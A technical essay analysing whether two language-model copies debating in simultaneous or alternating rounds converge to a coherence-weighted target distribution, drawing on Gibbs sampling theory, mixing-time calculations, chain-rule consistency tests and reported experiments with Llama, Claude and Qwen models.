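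A higher β also makes the effect of the openings last longer. At β = 4, a synchronous debate that starts from the target takes more than 1,100 rounds for its share of matching pairs to fall to 75%. Someone who watched only twenty rounds would see almost perfect matching and might conclude that the copies were anticipating each other. If the openings were mismatched, the debate would stay mismatched for just as long.

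In the limit of infinite β, each copy always gives its most likely reply, which here is an argument on the opponent's topic. Suppose the copy in favour opens with safety and its opponent with trade. If the copies take turns, the next reply matches the opponent's topic and the debate settles there. If they answer at the same time, the copy in favour switches to trade while its opponent switches to safety, and they keep swapping topics every round forever. Every round is mismatched, so picking a random round of a long debate, as in the convergence theorem, doesn't help.

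The two lines explain why the cycle has exactly two steps. At infinite β, a new reply never lowers the joint probability of an argument and the reply to it. If no two replies tie for best, each line therefore stops at a pair of arguments that are each the best reply to the other. If both lines stop at the same pair, the text of the debate stops changing. If they stop at different pairs, say (a, b) and (a′, b′), the rounds alternate between a with b′ and a′ with b.

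The two-topic example is an unfavorable case in one respect, because its two matching pairs tie for the highest coherence. If one pair is clearly the best, a high enough β gives that pair nearly all of the target's probability, and independent draws from the two marginals will then usually produce that pair too. In the sauces example, the long-run share of combinations with mayonnaise on only one food falls from about 43% at β = 4 to about 10% at β = 8.

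But to reach that long run, each line has to find the best pair by itself, and a high β makes such moves rare. Until then, the pairs depend on the openings. At β = 8, about 22% of runs with separately drawn openings would start with mayonnaise in only one of the two lines, and they would produce mismatched pairs until one line switched. Ties or near ties are also likely in real debates, since people can make most points in many equally natural ways.

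### The same problem in statistics and game theory

Statisticians ran into this problem when they tried to speed up Gibbs sampling by running its steps in parallel. *Probabilistic Duality for Parallel Gibbs Sampling without Graph Coloring* (2016) traces early attempts to resample every variable at once to Geman and Geman's original work, and notes that the sampler then usually does not converge to the target distribution.

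The usual remedy is to colour the variables so that any two that directly affect each other have different colours. The sampler then redraws all variables of one colour together, then all those of the next. In *Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2011), Gonzalez, Low and colleagues built such a "Chromatic" sampler, which is guaranteed to draw from the target distribution. They also showed how it relates to the fully synchronous sampler when two colours are enough.

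A debate is the smallest case that needs two colours, because it has two variables and each affects the other. Each copy gets its own colour, so the Chromatic sampler has the copies take turns. Colouring saves time when many variables have no direct effect on each other, but it saves none here.

A milder form of the problem arises when processors redraw variables without waiting for each other, so that some use out-of-date values. De Sa, Olukotun and Ré (2016), in *Ensuring Rapid Mixing and Low Bias for Asynchronous Gibbs Sampling*, found that this can bias the samples and slow convergence, although experiments suggest that the method works well for many models. Two variables that strongly influence each other, both redrawn in every step, are close to the worst case. An out-of-date value matters less when the redraw depends on thousands of values.

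The two-step cycle also has a longer history in the study of threshold networks, where each member has two possible states and adopts one if enough of its neighbours are in it. Haslegrave and Cannings (2016) note that such rules arise naturally in a coordination game, where players gain by matching their neighbours, if each player chooses the best response to the current situation. A network with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, but that alone doesn't guarantee a short cycle. Goles and Olivos, and independently Poljak and Sůra, proved that when all members update at once, the network always ends up either settling into a fixed state or alternating between two.

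*On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (2012) states the same result in terms of the players, each of whom eventually settles on one action or switches every time. It also shows that in a network without loops, the cycle begins after at most as many steps as there are players. Two debaters form such a network, and at infinite β the two-topic debate follows a threshold rule in which each copy chooses safety exactly when its opponent did. The mismatched debate in the example cycles from the start.

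These theorems assume that influence is mutual, meaning that if one member responds to another, the other responds in the same way. In a debate, the chain rule condition serves as this assumption, because it makes both copies draw from one table and so gives them a common payoff. Without mutual influence, longer cycles are possible, and copies with competing rewards can cycle even when they take turns.

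At finite β, the copies' noisy best responses are an example of logit-response dynamics. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, studied how much the long-run outcome depends on who may revise their choice and when. They allowed any revision rule, including one under which everybody revises at once.

In the two-topic debate, with the same game, payoffs and player habits, the long-run distribution depends on whether the copies revise in turn or at the same time. When one copy revises at a time, the probability of the mismatched pairs approaches zero as β rises, but when both revise every time, each of the four pairs has a probability of one quarter at every finite β.

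Language models can have a similar problem within a single text. A masked language model fills in blanks using the visible words around them. Given "The capital of ___ is ___", it might reasonably put France or Italy in the first blank and Paris or Rome in the second. If it draws both words at once, it can produce "The capital of France is Rome", because each draw depends only on the visible words. If it fills one blank and then processes the sentence again, its choice for the second blank can depend on the first word.

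Qiu and colleagues accept a comparable approximation elsewhere in their paper. To save computation when there are many questions, their Algorithm 2 keeps a random share γ of the current answers and redraws the rest at the same time, basing each new answer only on the kept answers and not on the other new ones. Here they say that the method is approximate, and they expect it to come close to the target when γ is near 1.

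In an experiment with 100 school mathematics problems, accuracy nevertheless improved most at γ = 0.25, the lowest value tested, where 75 answers were redrawn at once. But over 40 rounds, γ = 0.25 redraws each answer about 30 times on average, compared with 6 times at γ = 0.85. Its advantage may therefore come from the extra attempts, so the result doesn't show that simultaneous redrawing is harmless.

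### Debaters who remember earlier rounds

Unlike in this model, copies in real synchronous debates can usually see every earlier round, including their own arguments, as Khan and colleagues' debaters could. The two lines then affect each other, because a copy answering an objection about shops can also return to what it said about safety. Arguments in the same round still cannot answer each other, but their shared history may keep them on related subjects.

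A simple version of memory shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, in each round of the two-topic debate at β = 1, each copy sometimes repeats its previous argument and otherwise answers its opponent's previous one. The copies decide independently whether to repeat themselves. In the long run, the share of matching same-round pairs is:

| Chance that a copy repeats itself | Matching same-round pairs |
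|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 89% |

When only one copy writes something new, it replies to an argument that stays in place, as in a sequential debate. The connection weakens in rounds when both change, and these become rarer as the copies repeat themselves more. Even a little persistence therefore restores much of the connection, so the 50% figure applies to debaters with no memory and shouldn't be taken as a prediction for debates that give each copy the full transcript. How much real debaters persist has to be measured. A model that tends to raise a new point every round would be near the top of the table.

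### Ways to restore the target

The simplest repair is for the copies to alternate. In Algorithm 3 this means changing one index, so that the copy in favour answers bₜ₊₁ instead of bₜ. Proposition 4.4 is then true as stated. Alternating is slower, though, because neither copy can write while the other is writing.

An experimenter who wants to keep simultaneous replies can instead read each argument alongside its reply. In the original high-street debate, this separates the conversation about safety from the one about trade.

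In a debate between two copies, ten rounds of simultaneous replies use as many calls to the model as ten rounds of turn-taking and can take half the time. Simultaneous replies produce two lines of ten replies each, while turn-taking produces one line of twenty. Two lines are better for getting two independent samples, but one long line is better if the debate needs many replies to move away from its opening.

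In a synchronous debate, the copies write their final arguments at the same time, so neither argument answers the other. The judge should read each one with the argument it answers, from the round before, rather than compare the two directly.

The remaining option is to toss a coin before each reply to choose which copy speaks. The convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues assumes this procedure, so its proof applies unchanged. Algorithm 2 does the same thing if there are two contexts and γ is one half, since it then keeps one argument and redraws the other. The drawback is that half the time the coin picks the copy that has just spoken, which then replaces its reply with another reply to the same argument, and the debate gets no further from its opening.

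Each copy can also decide independently whether to reply, without a coin that both can see. *A Simple Parallel and Distributed Sampling Technique* (2018) describes a sampler in which each variable independently attempts an update with a low probability. Neighbours may update together so long as their changes don't conflict. Under the strictest version of this rule for a debate, each copy would reply with probability one half, and if both replied, both replies would be discarded. Every remaining reply then answers an argument that hasn't changed in the meantime, so the pair converges to the target, although on average only half of the attempts produce a reply that is kept.

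## How many rounds does convergence take?

We can calculate exactly how many rounds turn-taking copies take to converge in the two-topic debate. The number rises from a few rounds at β = 1 to several thousand at β = 4.

### Mixing time in the two-topic debate

Statisticians usually measure how far a random process is from its long-run distribution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. De Sa and colleagues define the mixing time as the first step at which this distance falls to a chosen level for every starting point.

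Suppose that the copies take turns at β = 1, and that a person has made the copy in favour open with safety. Under the target it would argue safety half the time, so the distance in round 1 is 0.5. (The reply adds nothing to the distance, because its probabilities are already right for the argument it answers.) The copy in favour argues the same topic in the next round with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If its chance of arguing safety is ½ + d in one round, its chance in the next is

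(½ + d) × 0.82 + (½ − d) × 0.18 = ½ + 0.64d.

Each round therefore multiplies the distance by 0.64. It halves in about 1.6 rounds, and nine rounds after the first it is below 0.01.

The number 0.64 is the second-largest eigenvalue of the debate's transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving between states. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one step multiplies a particular pattern of probabilities. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its pattern is the stationary distribution. The other patterns are departures from that distribution, and the one whose eigenvalue is closest to 1 in size lasts longest. The spectral gap is 1 minus the size of that eigenvalue, here 0.36, and a smaller gap means slower mixing.

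*Convergence Rates of Two-Component MCMC Samplers* (Qin and Jones, 2020) shows that for any two-part Gibbs sampler that updates its parts in turn, this factor is the square of the maximal correlation between the parts. The maximal correlation is the strongest correlation between the two sides that can be obtained by assigning a numerical score to every argument on each side. In the two-topic debate, scoring safety as 1 and trade as −1 gives a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.8² = 0.64.

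A debate is therefore slow to forget its opening when each side's argument is a good guide to the other's. Raising β strengthens that link:

| β | Factor per round | Rounds to halve the distance | Rounds from 0.5 to below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 14 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 126 | 713 |
| 4 | 0.9994 | 1,100 | 6,400 |

At higher values of β, each increase of 1 multiplies the wait by about nine, because a matching pair is nine times as likely as a mismatched one in the original table. At β = 4, only one reply in about 6,600 changes the subject. Someone who read fifty rounds would see the two copies discussing only safety and might think the debate had converged, even though half of all debates in the target distribution are about trade.

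Khan and colleagues' debates lasted three rounds. In this example, a copy that had to open with safety still argues safety 70% of the time in round 3 at β = 1, 95% at β = 2, and almost always at β = 4.

### The price of a high β

In the two-topic debate the whole delay comes from the imposed opening. The sauces example is a better test, because there the later rounds have real work to do. Let each of the rare combinations have a probability of 0.01:

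| β | Mayonnaise on both, after one exchange | Mayonnaise on both, under the target | Rounds to halve a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 31% | 45% | 85 |
| 4 | 28% | 73% | 38,000 |

In this example, the sampler mixes quickly at β = 1, but the first exchange already reaches the target, so later rounds bring it no closer. At β = 4, the target strongly favours the most coherent pair, but the sampler so rarely crosses between the two groups of sauces that it needs tens of thousands of rounds to get halfway to the target.

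### Replying at once, or by the toss of a coin

When both copies reply at once, each of the two parallel conversations advances by one reply per round instead of two. At β = 1, the influence of the openings is multiplied by 0.8 each round, so it takes about 3.1 rounds to halve. Part of this influence changes sign every round because one eigenvalue is −0.8. If the copy in favour opens with safety and its opponent opens with trade, the copy in favour argues safety with probability 10% in the next round, then 82%, 24% and 70%. The probability alternates below and above 50%, getting closer to it each round.

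If a simultaneous round takes half as long as a sequential one, the influence of the openings takes the same amount of time to fade in both kinds of debate, but the simultaneous debate uses twice as many model calls.

With many variables, the delay can be much longer. De Sa and colleagues constructed a model in which updating on out-of-date values makes the mixing time exponentially longer. This doesn't happen with two memoryless copies, because each of their conversations is an ordinary turn-taking debate.

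If a coin toss decides who speaks, the debate still reaches the right distribution, but more slowly than with turn-taking. Qin and Jones show that if turn-taking multiplies the distance to that distribution by ρ per round, a fair coin multiplies it by exactly (1 + √ρ) / 2 per reply in the long run. For the two-topic debate at β = 1, the coin multiplies the distance by 0.9 per reply, or 0.81 per two replies, while turn-taking multiplies it by 0.64 per round of two replies. In general, one round of turn-taking reduces the distance at least as much as four coin-toss replies, so the coin at least doubles the number of calls.

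In the convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues, the randomly picked pair may come from an early round, which further delays convergence. Even with turn-taking at β = 1, the run needs about 139 rounds before a randomly picked pair comes within 0.01 of the target, whereas the pair in round 10 is already that close. A pair from a late round is therefore a better sample than one picked at random from the whole run.

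### Annealing and fresh starts

Simulated annealing, which raises β gradually, can ease this trade-off. In the sauces example, about 400 rounds at β = 2 bring the share with mayonnaise on both foods close to 45%. If β then jumps to 4, the share barely moves for thousands of rounds. This share is better than the 28% from starting at β = 4, but well short of 73%.

A slow enough schedule for increasing β leads to the best pair. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) recounts that Geman and Geman conjectured this for a β that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Gidas proved it, and Hajek later showed that the logarithmic schedule is both necessary and sufficient.

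Such a schedule is slow in the sauce example. The chance that one reply leaves the mustard-and-ketchup group is roughly proportional to (0.01 / 0.165)^β, or 16.5^−β. The sampler is certain to leave eventually only if these chances sum to infinity over all future replies, so β can grow no faster than about ln n / ln 16.5, where n is the number of replies so far. On that schedule, β reaches 4 after about 74,000 replies and 8 after about 5.5 billion.

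Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas compare logarithmic schedules to an exhaustive search and consider them typically too slow for practical use. Most people instead multiply β by a constant at each step, which is much faster but has few guarantees.

Another method, parallel tempering, runs several debates at different values of β and occasionally proposes that two of them swap their current pairs. The swap always goes ahead if it gives the debate with the higher β the more coherent pair, and sometimes goes ahead otherwise. Swapping moves coherent pairs found by the low-β debates, which explore more widely, to the high-β debate.

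Starting several separate debates is simpler. De Sa and colleagues point out that running independent samplers side by side produces more samples but doesn't produce accurate ones any sooner. If one debate needs 38,000 more rounds to halve its error, so does each of twenty run in parallel. But someone who only wants the most coherent pair doesn't need an accurate sample. At β = 4, if ten separate runs choose their own openings, there is a 96% chance that at least one begins with mayonnaise. Comparing the coherence of the results after one exchange each would then identify the best pair. This works because the example has only two groups of sauces. Nobody knows how many such groups of arguments a real question has, or how often a model would open with an argument from the best one.

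Starting debates from several openings also helps check for convergence. If debates that open with safety still differ from debates that open with trade after fifty rounds, they haven't converged, even if each one looks steady. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that they have converged. With three self-chosen openings at β = 4, there is a 37% chance that none begins with mayonnaise, in which case all three runs would agree but miss the best pair.

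### What "tractable" means

Qiu and colleagues call coherence optimization tractable. In a remark after their theorem, they explain that they mean each step takes little compute, because the model redraws only one answer, and that in their experiments the sampler reached highly coherent answers in a feasible number of rounds. They don't claim that it finds the most coherent answers in a reasonable time in the worst case, and they acknowledge that the spectral gap can shrink as β grows.

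They advise keeping β moderate and stopping early. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on the starting point and the number of rounds as well as on the target. An experimenter who follows this advice may never reach the state the theorem describes.

### Forty rounds of school mathematics

Qiu and colleagues report two sets of long runs in which a language model answers many questions and repeatedly redraws its answers with some of its other answers in the prompt. The runs show how repeated redrawing behaves in practice, but because neither set is a two-sided debate, we can't infer from them how many rounds a debate needs.

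The school mathematics experiment from the previous section tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on problems from the GSM8K collection. Qiu and colleagues ran it 100 times, with a new set of 100 problems each time. At the best setting, which redrew 75 answers at a time, average accuracy rose from 24.86% to 35.58% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run came near round 20 on average, and accuracy in those best rounds averaged 45.90%.

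The average peak of 45.90% overstates the accuracy that a user could expect, because finding a run's best round requires knowing the correct answers, and the best of 40 noisy scores is high partly by luck. Suppose that the true accuracy were 35.58% in every round. On 100 equally hard problems, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points. The best of 40 independent scores would then be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, at roughly 46%. Luck raises the peak by less than this in the real runs, because successive rounds share some answers and some problems are harder than others.

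Qiu and colleagues conclude from the timing of the peaks that most of the gain comes in about the first 20 rounds. But peaks scattered at random over a 40-round run would also average about round 20. The reported standard error implies that the peaks had a standard deviation of about 16 rounds, compared with 11.5 for an even scatter, so individual runs evidently peaked at very different times.

An appendix measures the peak in two ways. At the same setting, accuracy averaged across runs peaks at 45.7% in round 30, while the average of each run's highest accuracy is 56.2%. Final accuracy in this evaluation was 44.9%, up from 23.3%. That gain is about twice as large as in the main experiment, although Qiu and colleagues describe the set-up as the same.

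The appendix also has more convincing evidence of improvement, from 200 problems that weren't used in the sampling. Accuracy on these rose from 30.5% to 38.1% at the setting that redrew 75 answers, and to about 40% at the three gentler settings. The redrawn answers therefore helped the model with new problems, possibly by recovering ability that the starting prompt hadn't brought out, since Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K. Qiu and colleagues caution that the figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts and scoring differ.

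### Collapse, and a sampler tied to its start

Qiu and colleagues changed the sampler for the mathematics runs after preliminary runs differed widely from one another and occasionally showed mode collapse, in which the answers fall into one narrow pattern and stay there. They suspected that the sampler was settling on answers that were coherent but wrong, and amplifying chance results from the early rounds.

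Mixing in the starting context reduced the collapse and made the runs more consistent. Each new answer had an even chance of coming from a prompt with the current answers or from one with the starting answers.

The remedy also changes what the sampler converges to. Suppose each reply in the two-topic debate at β = 1 had an even chance of answering the opponent's latest argument or an opening argument about safety. The debate would settle faster, with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor of 0.16 per round instead of 0.64, but it would settle at 83% safety instead of 50%. A sampler that keeps returning to its starting point remains affected by it however long it runs, so the improvement in the mathematics runs is not evidence that they approached the theorem's target.

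### Two thousand rounds and a change of style

The longest run used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and 16 questions. Twelve were scientific, such as how photosynthesis works, and four were emotional, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds the model wrote 32,768 answers. Qiu and colleagues converted the answers to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts, to track how alike the answers were.

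The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which changed little. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore" the creativity of biochemistry. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as the sampler settling on one consistent persona instead of keeping a mixture. They call the setup "lightly cherry-picked" because they chose the one with the clearest effect. Two other setups showed a similar pattern less consistently.

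In this run, the stylistic similarity between answers to the same type of question rose and then levelled off, but the similarity between scientific and emotional answers was still rising after 2,048 rounds. An experimenter who tracked only the first measure would have declared convergence too early. The run didn't measure correctness, so it leaves open whether the answers became more or less accurate.

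A single run also cannot show whether the emotional style dominates the target distribution or the sampler merely got stuck there. A second run that started with every question answered in a dry, scientific style could help distinguish these. If it also drifted towards the emotional style, the starting point would be a less likely explanation for the first run's result.

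## Do language models meet the conditions of the theorem?

Real debates meet the theorem's conditions only in part. The theorem assumes that both copies' replies fit one joint distribution. Researchers have found that language models don't fit one exactly, though mostly in tests outside debate. The theorem also assumes that each reply depends only on the opponent's latest argument, but most debaters read the whole transcript. It applies β to whole arguments, while a model's temperature setting acts on single tokens (the words or word pieces it generates one at a time). Finally, it assumes that the debate can get from any pair of arguments to any other, but common settings that discard unlikely tokens can make some arguments impossible.

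### Scoring a pair in both orders

To test the chain rule condition, an experimenter can have the model score an argument a and a reply b in both orders, and compute the discrepancy in bits:

d = log2 p(a) + log2 p(b | a) − log2 p(b) − log2 p(a | b).

If the condition holds, d is zero for every pair.

*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) ran this test on pairs of neighbouring words. The researchers hid both words, had a model fill them in from left to right and from right to left, and compared the probabilities it gave to the true pair. They found significant inconsistencies in 16 of 18 models on news articles and in all 18 on Wikipedia text. Their statistical test looks for discrepancies that lean in one direction, so a model with large but balanced discrepancies could have passed. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old.

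In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) applied a two-order test to current models that predict missing entries in tables of data. Every model failed on every dataset. These aren't language models, but they have a similar design, and their makers train them specifically to approximate Bayesian prediction.

In a debate, some pairs of arguments must fail the condition badly, because they are much more probable in one order than in the other. "Then ambulances will have no way through" is a natural reply to the proposal for a barrier, but a strange way to open a debate. Suppose that the barrier argument has probability 0.1 as an opening and the ambulance argument has probability 0.3 as a reply to it, so the pair has probability 0.03. If the ambulance argument has probability 0.001 as an opening, the pair can't have a probability above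 0.001 in the other order, even if the barrier argument is certain to follow. The discrepancy between the two orders is therefore at least 4.9 bits.

Klötergens and colleagues also prove that any model that passes the two-order test must pass a weaker one, which for a debate is

p(a) = Σ p(b) × p(a | b).

The copy in favour should make each argument equally often whether it speaks first or replies to an opening by its opponent. An experimenter could check this without access to the model's probabilities by comparing the topics of many openings with those of many replies. A debater will usually fail if the test compares exact wording, because replies contain phrases such as "my opponent overlooks" that openings don't.

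But a long debate uses its opening only once. Its long-run behaviour depends on the two reply rules, p(b | a) and p(a | b), and these may fit a joint distribution even if the openings don't. When every reply has positive probability, they fit one exactly when

p(b | a) × p(a′ | b) × p(b′ | a′) × p(a | b′) = p(b′ | a) × p(a′ | b′) × p(b | a′) × p(a | b)

for every choice of two arguments on each side. The left-hand side is the probability of going round a loop of four arguments, and the right-hand side is the probability of going round it in the opposite direction. If the two always agree, a turn-taking debate converges to the joint distribution behind the reply rules, raised to the power β. The logarithm of that distribution may differ from the coherence that Qiu and colleagues calculate, because their calculation includes the probability of the opening.

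Reply rules can also fail this test. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) notes, citing statistical work from the 1970s and 1980s, that a set of conditional probabilities may have no joint distribution that fits them all.

### Are a model's predictions Bayesian?

Qiu and colleagues expect the chain rule to hold approximately because in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, may approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by checking for the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and then generates 25 more. The generated tosses contain no new evidence, so the model's prediction for the next toss, averaged over many such continuations, should stay the same.

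Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. On continuations of 25 tosses, most models behaved much like a Bayesian reference model, although GPT-4 often didn't. Deviations were more frequent on continuations of 100 tosses. Most of the models also deviated on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on invented patient records written in words. They point out that even a small chance of error at each step becomes substantial over a long sequence, which is a concern for long debates too.

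Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these failures but argue that they often make predictions only slightly worse. With 256 coin tosses in the prompt, and after slight smoothing, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were 0.020 bits per toss worse than those of an ideal Bayesian. For a model twice the size, the gap was 0.011 bits. They traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position. Small models they trained without it had no measurable order effects.

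A small error per prediction can still matter for whole arguments. An error of 0.02 bits per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 4 bits over 200 tokens. This changes the argument's probability by a factor of 16, and at β = 4 by a factor of about 65,000. Chlon and colleagues also limit their argument to cases where the order carries no information, as with coin tosses. In a debate the order usually carries information, since debaters reply to earlier arguments.

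Order effects persist in newer models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models collections of labeled items and varied the positions of items with different labels. Accuracy differed between the best and worst arrangements by at least 40 percentage points for every model, and by around 90 for Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that the effect depends on the task. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed at most 0.5% of Gemini models' results on school mathematics but 32–54% on programming problems. The paper attributes this difference to mathematics problems having one correct answer, while programs can take many forms. Debate arguments, like programs, can take many forms.

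These two experiments rearranged material already in the prompt, but in the debate the theorem describes, the prompt contains only one argument, so there is nothing to rearrange. Passing a rearrangement test also wouldn't show that a model follows the chain rule. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that a model can ignore the order of its context and still violate the martingale property. The best evidence would come from running the two-order and loop tests on whole arguments from actual debates.

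Training may make models less sensitive to the order in which they receive information. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on psychology experiments became almost insensitive to the order of trials in a task where the trials were independent.

### The last speaker shapes the pair

If the two reply rules don't fit one joint distribution, a turn-taking debate can still converge, but the pair distribution then depends on who spoke last. Take a debate with two topics in which the copy against the proposition stays on its opponent's topic 90% of the time, while the copy in favour does so only 60% of the time. Neither copy prefers one topic to the other. In the long run, the probabilities are:

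| Pair | After the copy against speaks | After the copy in favour speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Both on safety | 45% | 30% |
| Both on trade | 45% | 30% |
| For: safety, against: trade | 5% | 20% |
| For: trade, against: safety | 5% | 20% |

The share of matching pairs alternates between 90% and 60% forever. Each column stays the same from one round to the next, so an experimenter who checks only at the end of each round would think the debate had converged. If the other copy had opened, they would see the other column.

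Fast convergence does not show that the condition holds. In this debate, each round multiplies the influence of the opening by 0.16, compared with 0.64 in the earlier debate, where both copies matched 90% of the time. If a coin toss decides who speaks, the share of matching pairs settles at 75%, so the same two copies can produce three different long-run results. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) describes the same effect in diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in various orders. When a model's conditional probabilities are incompatible, the order helps determine the text.

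Small errors also matter more at high β. Suppose both copies match 90% of the time, except that the copy in favour returns to safety after 15% of trade arguments instead of 10%. At β = 1, its long-run share of safety arguments rises from 50% to 56%. At β = 4, it rises to 79%, because changes of subject are so rare that a slight excess in one direction determines which subject most of the debate is about.

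Qiu and colleagues reply that their algorithms don't need the chain rule to hold exactly. They say that equating coherence with joint log-probability requires it, but that the sampler works directly on how well each answer predicts the others and will "converge to high-quality d-policies regardless". A d-policy is a set of answers, one for each question, so in a debate it is a pair of arguments. Qiu and colleagues also mention an alternative objective, mutual predictability, which is well defined without the chain rule. For a debate, it is log2 p(a | b) + log2 p(b | a).

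The procedure still runs when coherence depends on the order of a pair, and it still has a long-run distribution if every reply has positive probability. But the proof that this distribution is the target requires coherence to be the same in either order. Without that, each pair has two coherence values, and nothing guarantees that the debate raises either of them.

When the chain rule fails, mutual predictability doesn't guarantee that a debate converges. Suppose the copy in favour stays on its opponent's topic 90% of the time, while its opponent changes the subject 90% of the time. All four combinations of topics then have the same mutual predictability, log2 0.9 + log2 0.1, so no combination scores higher than the others. At infinite β the copies cycle through the four combinations forever, even though they take turns. We therefore need experiments to find out whether debates produce good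 arguments when the chain rule fails.

Qiu and colleagues also expect order effects to be mild because their prompts contain a well-mixed sequence of examples. This is plausible for a hundred mathematics problems in random order, but a debater's prompt contains a single argument, always from the other side.

### Debaters who read the whole transcript

When the copies can read every earlier round, as in most debate experiments, the state of the debate is the entire transcript. The transcript gets longer every round, so the debate never returns to an earlier state. There is therefore no stationary distribution over transcripts, and the theorem doesn't apply.

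Memory can reverse the theorem's conclusion about openings, even for a perfectly Bayesian model. Suppose that both copies choose safety with probability

(1 + number of safety arguments so far) / (2 + number of all arguments so far),

and trade otherwise. This rule gives any sequence of topics the same probability in every order, so it satisfies the chain rule exactly. If a person opens with safety, the next argument is about safety with probability 2/3. Averaged over many debates, so is every later argument, however long the debates last.

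In each debate, the share of safety arguments approaches some value. But the value differs from one debate to the next, and on average the opening's influence never fades. Falck and colleagues explain that this follows from the martingale property in general, because the property makes the model's predictions converge in each run to a random limit.

If the software drops arguments more than, say, five rounds old, the last five rounds form a finite state and the debate can converge again. If it does, it converges to a distribution over five-round stretches of debate, and that distribution may be unrelated to the target.

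Qiu and colleagues' simple bootstrap is closer to an ordinary debate, because each answer depends on all the earlier ones and the model never redraws an answer. A debate fits this scheme if we treat "What is your first argument for P?", "What is your second?" and so on as separate questions. A ten-round debate then has twenty questions. At β = 1, by the chain rule, the finished transcript is an exact sample from the model's joint distribution over the twenty answers.

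The proof of Proposition 4.5, the error bound for β near 1, assumes that the questions come in random order. It also assumes that after enough answers, the prediction for any new question approaches a fixed distribution, whatever the earlier answers were. A debate has a fixed order of speaking, and a useful reply depends heavily on what the opponent has just said, so the proof doesn't apply to debates. The proposition also compares two distributions over transcripts of a fixed length, so it doesn't show that anything settles as a debate gets longer.

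An experimenter can satisfy the theorem's condition by showing each copy only the opponent's latest argument, but the copies may then repeat or contradict themselves. To test how much the earlier rounds matter in an ordinary debate, the experimenter could replace them with rounds from another debate, keep the latest argument fixed, and see how much the replies change. If they barely change, the memoryless theory may be a reasonable approximation.

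### Temperature acts on tokens

A model's temperature setting raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature, whereas β acts on the whole argument. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods give different distributions.

For example, suppose that an argument begins with token X (probability 0.6) or token Y (probability 0.4). Ten equally likely endings can follow X, so each argument that starts with X has probability 0.06. Only one ending can follow Y. At β = 2, sampling whole arguments gives X a weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and Y a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so Y comes up 82% of the time. Sampling token by token gives X a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and Y the same 0.16, so Y comes up 31% of the time.

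| β | Chance of Y, whole arguments | Chance of Y, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 82% | 31% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 16% |

Raising β therefore moves the two methods in opposite directions. Token-level sampling becomes more likely to pick a first token with a high total probability, even if each of its continuations is unlikely, while whole-argument sampling becomes more likely to pick a first token that begins a single likely argument.

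A debate run at a temperature of 0.5 doesn't converge to the target for β = 2. The proof requires each reply to have a probability proportional to p(b | a)^β, which token-level sampling doesn't produce. The replies may not fit any joint distribution, so the last speaker could affect the result even if the underlying model satisfied the chain rule perfectly. Using a temperature of 1 avoids this problem but removes most of the reason for holding further rounds.

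Karan and Du sample whole sequences with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Starting from a complete text x, their method picks a random position, keeps everything before it and has the model write a new ending. The result, x′, replaces x with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^β / p(x)^β] × [g(x | x′) / g(x′ | x)]),

where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The first ratio favours likelier texts, and the second corrects for how easily the model proposes them. The method needs only ratios of probabilities, so it never has to add up the probabilities of all possible texts.

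In the example with X and Y, if the model rewrites the whole argument each time without any temperature adjustment, the acceptance ratio at β = 2 simplifies to p(x′) / p(x). A proposed move from an argument that starts with X to the one that starts with Y is always accepted, since 0.4 / 0.06 is more than 1. A proposed move back is accepted 15% of the time. These moves balance when Y has 82% of the probability, which matches the target distribution.

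For long texts, Karan and Du build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempt ten revisions after each block. At β = 4, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%. Ordinary token-level sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 reached 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't require whole-sequence sampling.

The method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Accuracy levelled off after about ten revisions per block, but this doesn't show that the sampler had reached its target. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as slow to mix because it often rewrites from positions where the model was already confident about the next token. The paper's version rewrites mostly from positions where the model is uncertain.

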